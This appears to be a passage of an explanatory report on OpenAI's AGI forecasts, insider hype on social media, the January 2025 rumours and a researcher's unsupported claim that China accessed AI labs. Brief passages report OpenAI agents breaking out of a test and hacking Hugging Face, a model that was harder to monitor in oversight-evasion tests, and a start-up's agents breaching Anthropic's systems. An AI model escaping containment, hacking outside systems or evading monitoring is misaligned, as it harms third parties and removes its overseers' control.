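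| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Very small discoveries by AI | 2026 | Met |
| April 2026 | Brockman | AGI | About 2028 | Met, in his opinion |
| August 2026 | Altman | An internal system he could call AGI | End of 2026 | Due this month |

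As for the small discoveries the leaders predicted, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. The leaders' record is decent overall, and they were right that progress would be fast. But only the forecaster can judge whether a forecast about AGI itself has come true.

Depue has no row in the table. His closest statement to a timeline was an October 2025 post that gave his team a small chance of leading to ASI, with no deadline. Brockman was talking about everything OpenAI does and Depue about one project with a few people on it, so the comparison doesn't show that Depue was more cautious than his bosses.

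Depue told readers that failure was the most likely outcome, whereas Altman has been that frank mostly about the past. In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had misjudged how quickly GPT-4 would upend the software industry, according to 凤凰网's transcript, *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026). He said people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways, and that he was partly glad because this made the transition smoother.

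That mistake was about the economy rather than the models, but it matters because OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most paid work. The obvious outside evidence of that would be companies using AI for most paid work. If habits delay that by years, a model could meet the definition long before anyone outside the lab could confirm it. People could also blame habits for the limited use of a model that doesn't meet the definition.

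Depue made most of his datable remarks while he worked for OpenAI. These include the November 2024 joke about a wall, in which he agreed with Altman's "there is no wall", the April 2025 interview about the Fiverr eval, and the October 2025 announcement. He may have written the June 2026 post on self-improvement before or after he left. Only the notice of his departure certainly dates from afterwards, and it doesn't contain anything about timelines. So it isn't possible to compare what he said as an employee with what he has said since leaving.

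### Which route to AGI?

Brockman was most definite about how OpenAI would reach AGI. He said "we have definitively answered that question" when discussing whether models trained mainly on text can lead to general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*. He called Sora an "incredible model" on "a different branch of the tech tree", and said that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power to pursue both branches at once. When the host asked whether OpenAI might be missing something crucial, Brockman accepted the risk and said, "You have to make a bet."

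Many researchers think the question is still open. The Decoder lists Yann LeCun, who argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and thinks AGI needs further breakthroughs as well as scaling. Jerry Tworek, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving the company, wants AI to learn skills in simulations of human work. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, rates language models very low at learning skills outside their training.

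Chollet's objection has held up worst. GPT-6.2's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, even with the help of an adapter, is strong evidence that this line of models can work out unfamiliar rules. The score doesn't settle LeCun's point about the physical world, since the test consists of small games on a grid. Brockman's claim looks more accurate now than it did in April, but "definitively" was too strong.

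Depue's team seems to have been a bet against this. In the post that Briefly quotes, he invited people to work in "uncharted territory", an unlikely description of the company's main product line. He and both Luhmans had worked on Sora, the branch that OpenAI later cut. One possible inference is that they were trying to reach superintelligence through video or world models (models that learn to predict how an environment changes), and that Brockman's choice ended the project.

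The coincidence is the only evidence for that. OpenAI has not published the team's method, and Depue had recently worked on language models there, so the idea could just as well have been a new way to train them. The safest inference is that in October 2025 OpenAI was willing to let a few people try something other than the obvious next step. Companies do this both when they are confident in their main plan and when they doubt it. Depue was also aiming at ASI, while Brockman was discussing AGI, so Depue could have thought that GPT models would reach AGI but that going much further would require something else.

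### Risk

OpenAI's leaders have said far more about risk than Depue has. OpenAI warned in its November 2025 statement that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) called the statement one of the company's starkest warnings yet. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said in *Event Replay* (2026) that the risks were "quite substantial" and that AI was arriving at "breakneck speed". By comparison, the Industrial Revolution took centuries and the internet a couple of decades. Achiam wanted new or larger social safety nets in case people couldn't adapt in time.

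Altman's tone changed most after OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, he told Allen that progress on alignment and safety would now probably limit how fast OpenAI could move. Later that month, he repeated that safety rather than business pressure had to set the pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If he means it, his timelines depend on safety research, which is harder to forecast than computing power.

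Depue's one traceable remark on the subject is his June 2026 post, where he said he was surprised by how little people had hesitated before building recursive self-improvement. He didn't name a company, but the description fits OpenAI fairly well, since it had published a date for an automated AI researcher eight months earlier.

Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra that summer to add safety testing, then released it while admitting that it was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. But OpenAI delayed only the release, and in September it was still aiming for March 2028. Delaying a release does little about self-improvement, because that would happen inside the lab, where OpenAI had already given other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

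## Are posts like his insider hype?

Critics of AI hype complain about posts that outsiders can't check and that the poster can pass off as jokes, and some of Depue's posts fit both descriptions. The usual explanation for hype is that AI company staff talk up progress because they profit from it, but this fits Depue only loosely, and his least defensible post made OpenAI look bad. No traceable critic has accused him of hype by name, and he has no traceable reply to the charge, so the criticism below is about posts by OpenAI staff in general.

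### The charge

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI company staff gain money and status when people believe that AGI is near.
2. Outsiders can't check hints about unreleased models.
3. Someone who posts a joke can disown it if it turns out wrong and take credit if it turns out right.
4. Followers treat the jokes and hints as leaks anyway.

If all four are true, staff posts will tend to make progress look faster than it is, even if nobody lies.

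In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, reported that employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose vested equity "likely worth millions of dollars". OpenAI backed away from those terms the same month, but a former employee who keeps shares still gains when the company does well. It is unclear whether Depue holds any shares.

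The motive for these posts matters less than how often lab staff post excited hints when there has been no breakthrough. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a lab has just made a breakthrough. If its staff would post such hints 80% of the time after a breakthrough and 60% of the time without one, seeing them should raise your estimate only to 25%. If they would post them only 10% of the time without one, your estimate should rise to 67%.

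### The January 2025 rumors

In January 2025 the OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer wrote on X that he missed the days "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". The Decoder took this to suggest that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to superintelligence (*OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"*, 2025). The post could equally have been banter, since McAleer named no method, model or date.

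Rumors followed, and Thane Ruthenis traced their sequence in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Anonymous accounts that claimed or implied a connection to OpenAI were posting excitedly about developments inside the company. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then suggested that OpenAI's staff seemed so optimistic because the new reasoning models could produce the data needed to train better ones. According to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, Branwen compared the improvement from 4o to o3 to the steady rise in the ratings of the Go program AlphaGo. Branwen thought o4 or o5 might be able to automate AI research.

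Ruthenis complains that people distorted this theory as they passed it around. Branwen had suggested that OpenAI's staff might feel close to superintelligence, which is a much weaker claim than saying they were close to it. Nolan's summary, in which the company itself may have "broken out", omits this distinction. Readers could also take the theory as confirmation of the excited posts, although Branwen was only trying to explain them.

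The anonymous accounts then began to imply that a newly trained model had frightened OpenAI's researchers. When the press reported on GPT-4b micro, an OpenAI model for biotechnology, the accounts added that the secret breakthrough was in health and longevity too. They changed their story to match the news, as you would expect if they were making it up. One of them claimed to be blackmailing OpenAI's management into letting the leaks continue.

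On Friday 17 January, OpenAI's Noam Brown complained of "lots of vague AI hype". He saw good reasons for optimism but also plenty of unsolved research problems, and said the company had not yet achieved superintelligence. The rumors continued. An Axios column about coming "super-agents" reported that OpenAI staff were telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. Futurism's *Axios of Evil* noted that the columnists admitted AI was still unreliable and made things up. Meanwhile, the anonymous accounts were promising ASI in "weeks, not years".

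On 20 January, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and wouldn't deploy it the following month, and asked followers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x". The accounts then quietened down.

Some fans thought Altman was blaming the wrong people. In *AI #101*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a reply to Altman from an account called Chubby, which said the hype came from OpenAI and its employees. Chubby's examples included Altman's essay about superintelligence in "a few thousand days", the cryptic strawberry photos that preceded o1 (code-named Strawberry) and a haiku about the singularity. Mowshowitz didn't object to Altman's request, but thought the need for it showed there was a problem.

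The only OpenAI employee Ruthenis found taking part under a real name was Brown, who was trying to calm things down. Ruthenis overlooked McAleer, although McAleer's post made no claim about a new model. Ruthenis leaned slightly towards thinking OpenAI had orchestrated the hype, but admitted that a company with a clear path to AGI would have little need to. Orchestration seems unlikely. OpenAI's staff had been publicly excited for weeks, which made it easy for strangers to pass as insiders.

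Depue doesn't appear in the coverage of this episode. But the episode supports the second and fourth steps of the argument, because followers treated posts as leaks without knowing whether the posters worked at OpenAI. Ruthenis also repeats Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that sceptics learn from false alarms to dismiss every alarming claim. A real whistleblower would then struggle to get anyone to listen.

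### Marketing or sincere optimism?

Other staff have made their claims openly. In December 2024, days after the full release of o1, OpenAI engineer Vahid Kazemi wrote that the company had already achieved AGI. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, quotes Kazemi's qualification that the model was "better than most humans at most tasks", not better than any human at any task.

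Al-Sibai called this definition convenient, and it is. Most people are bad at most tasks because they have never learned them. The average person can't draft a contract or translate Portuguese, so a model could beat most people at both and still be much worse than a lawyer or a translator. Al-Sibai added that no AI could yet compete with human workers in any serious and general way. Kazemi's claim was an overstatement, but he defined his terms and was talking about a model that anyone could pay to try, so readers didn't have to take an insider's word for it.

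Some academics think the companies' forecasts are simply marketing. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, quotes Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who said that businesses had made big investments "and they have to pay off". Kersting thought warnings also helped the companies, because a firm that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else makes the public depend on it. The report also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

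The survey is evidence about whether the forecasts were right, not whether the forecasters were sincere. It also came before most of the recent progress, so it is weak evidence about AGI now. Kersting's explanation is very hard to test, because if both optimism and alarm count as marketing, almost nothing an employee could post would be evidence against it. Kersting was also talking about companies and their bosses, who have investors to satisfy, and a researcher joking on X may not be trying to market anything.

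Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, gave Barfield a simpler explanation, that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI soon. If 40% of those 200 join AI companies and only 10% of the other 800 do, the companies end up with 80 optimists and 80 others. Half the researchers at the companies are then optimists, compared with 20% of researchers overall, even though nobody has learned anything secret. This is a reason to discount a lab's optimism somewhat, even if everyone there is honest.

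### What can be said for Depue

The best defense of insiders is that they see results early. Depue saw o3's high scores on ARC-AGI before the public did. It's unclear from his account whether he saw them before or after his November 2024 joke about a wall, but the early gains he describes probably gave him some private reason for confidence. Confidentiality also explains why such posts are vague, since a researcher who has seen an unpublished result can hint at it or keep quiet, but can't show the evidence.

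He was also frank about his own prospects. In October 2025 he gave his new team only a small chance of leading to ASI, which would be odd if he were trying to make ASI sound imminent. But long odds attract the kind of ambitious researcher he wanted to recruit, and they protect his reputation if the project fails. Still, his estimate was much more candid than McAleer's suggestion that OpenAI already knew how to create superintelligence.

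He also expressed unease in his June 2026 post about recursive self-improvement, which he may have written after leaving. Unease doesn't help sell ChatGPT, and someone who wanted to exaggerate probably wouldn't have added that he was "not a foomer".

### The claim about China

Another post from June 2026 is much harder to defend. Depue asserted that China had full access to the internal systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, but he published no evidence. The post's exact wording is hard to trace, so only the gist is reliable.

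His job supports the claim less than it seems to. He trained models at OpenAI, and he wouldn't normally have learned from that work which systems foreign intelligence services had broken into. He would have known even less about Anthropic's systems, since he is not known to have worked there. He could have heard something from colleagues in security, but then he was repeating a rumor, and readers couldn't tell whether he was.

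The nearest later evidence involves a different intruder, Cathedral, a start-up whose founders had worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency. In October 2026 Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents could reach data including meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). They got in through other companies' business software, after Cathedral had spent several days failing to breach Anthropic's own.

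Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not touched its AI systems' code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic had found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. But Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report for The Washington Post and thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

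This makes it more plausible that a government could get into some of Anthropic's systems, because a state has far more time and people than a start-up. It doesn't show that China did, and it isn't evidence about OpenAI. The word "full" also makes Depue's claim much stronger, since an intruder can read a company's Slack messages without getting anywhere near its models.

The China post doesn't fit the profit motive either. If Depue still owns OpenAI shares, telling people that a foreign government has free access to the company probably wouldn't raise their value. But as with the January 2025 rumors, readers had to trust someone's inside knowledge without knowing whether he had any.

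### Judging a post

To judge whether a post like this is hype, it helps to ask whether outsiders can check its claims, whether it gives a date, whether it gives odds, what the author gains from it, and whether later evidence supported it.

The most important of the five questions is whether the claim can be checked, because later evidence can't settle a claim nobody can test. A date keeps the author from saying "not yet" forever. Odds show how surprised the author would be to be wrong, although it takes many forecasts to tell whether someone's odds are any good. The question about the author's gain is the weakest, since people often profit from saying true things, so a gain is mainly a reason to look harder at the other answers.

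Here is how two of Depue's posts do:

| Question | "Wall" joke, November 2024 | China post, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check it? | Roughly, from benchmark scores | No |
| Does it have a date? | No | It is about the present, but gives no start date |
| Does it give odds? | No | No |
| What does he gain? | He defends his employer and gets public praise from Altman | Attention |
| Did later evidence agree? | Mostly | Unknown |

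The joke holds up better, but only because there were public scores to check it against. People also remember it because it turned out well, which gives it an unfair advantage. Someone who posts constantly will get some things right by luck, and nobody has counted the misses in Depue's feed.

The China post could have passed most of these tests with a little more detail. Suppose he had written that he was 70% sure Chinese intelligence had read OpenAI's internal messages during 2025, and that he had heard this from two people on OpenAI's security team. Outsiders still couldn't have confirmed it that day, but they would have known how confident he was and where the claim came from. A later indictment or company disclosure could then have shown whether he was right.
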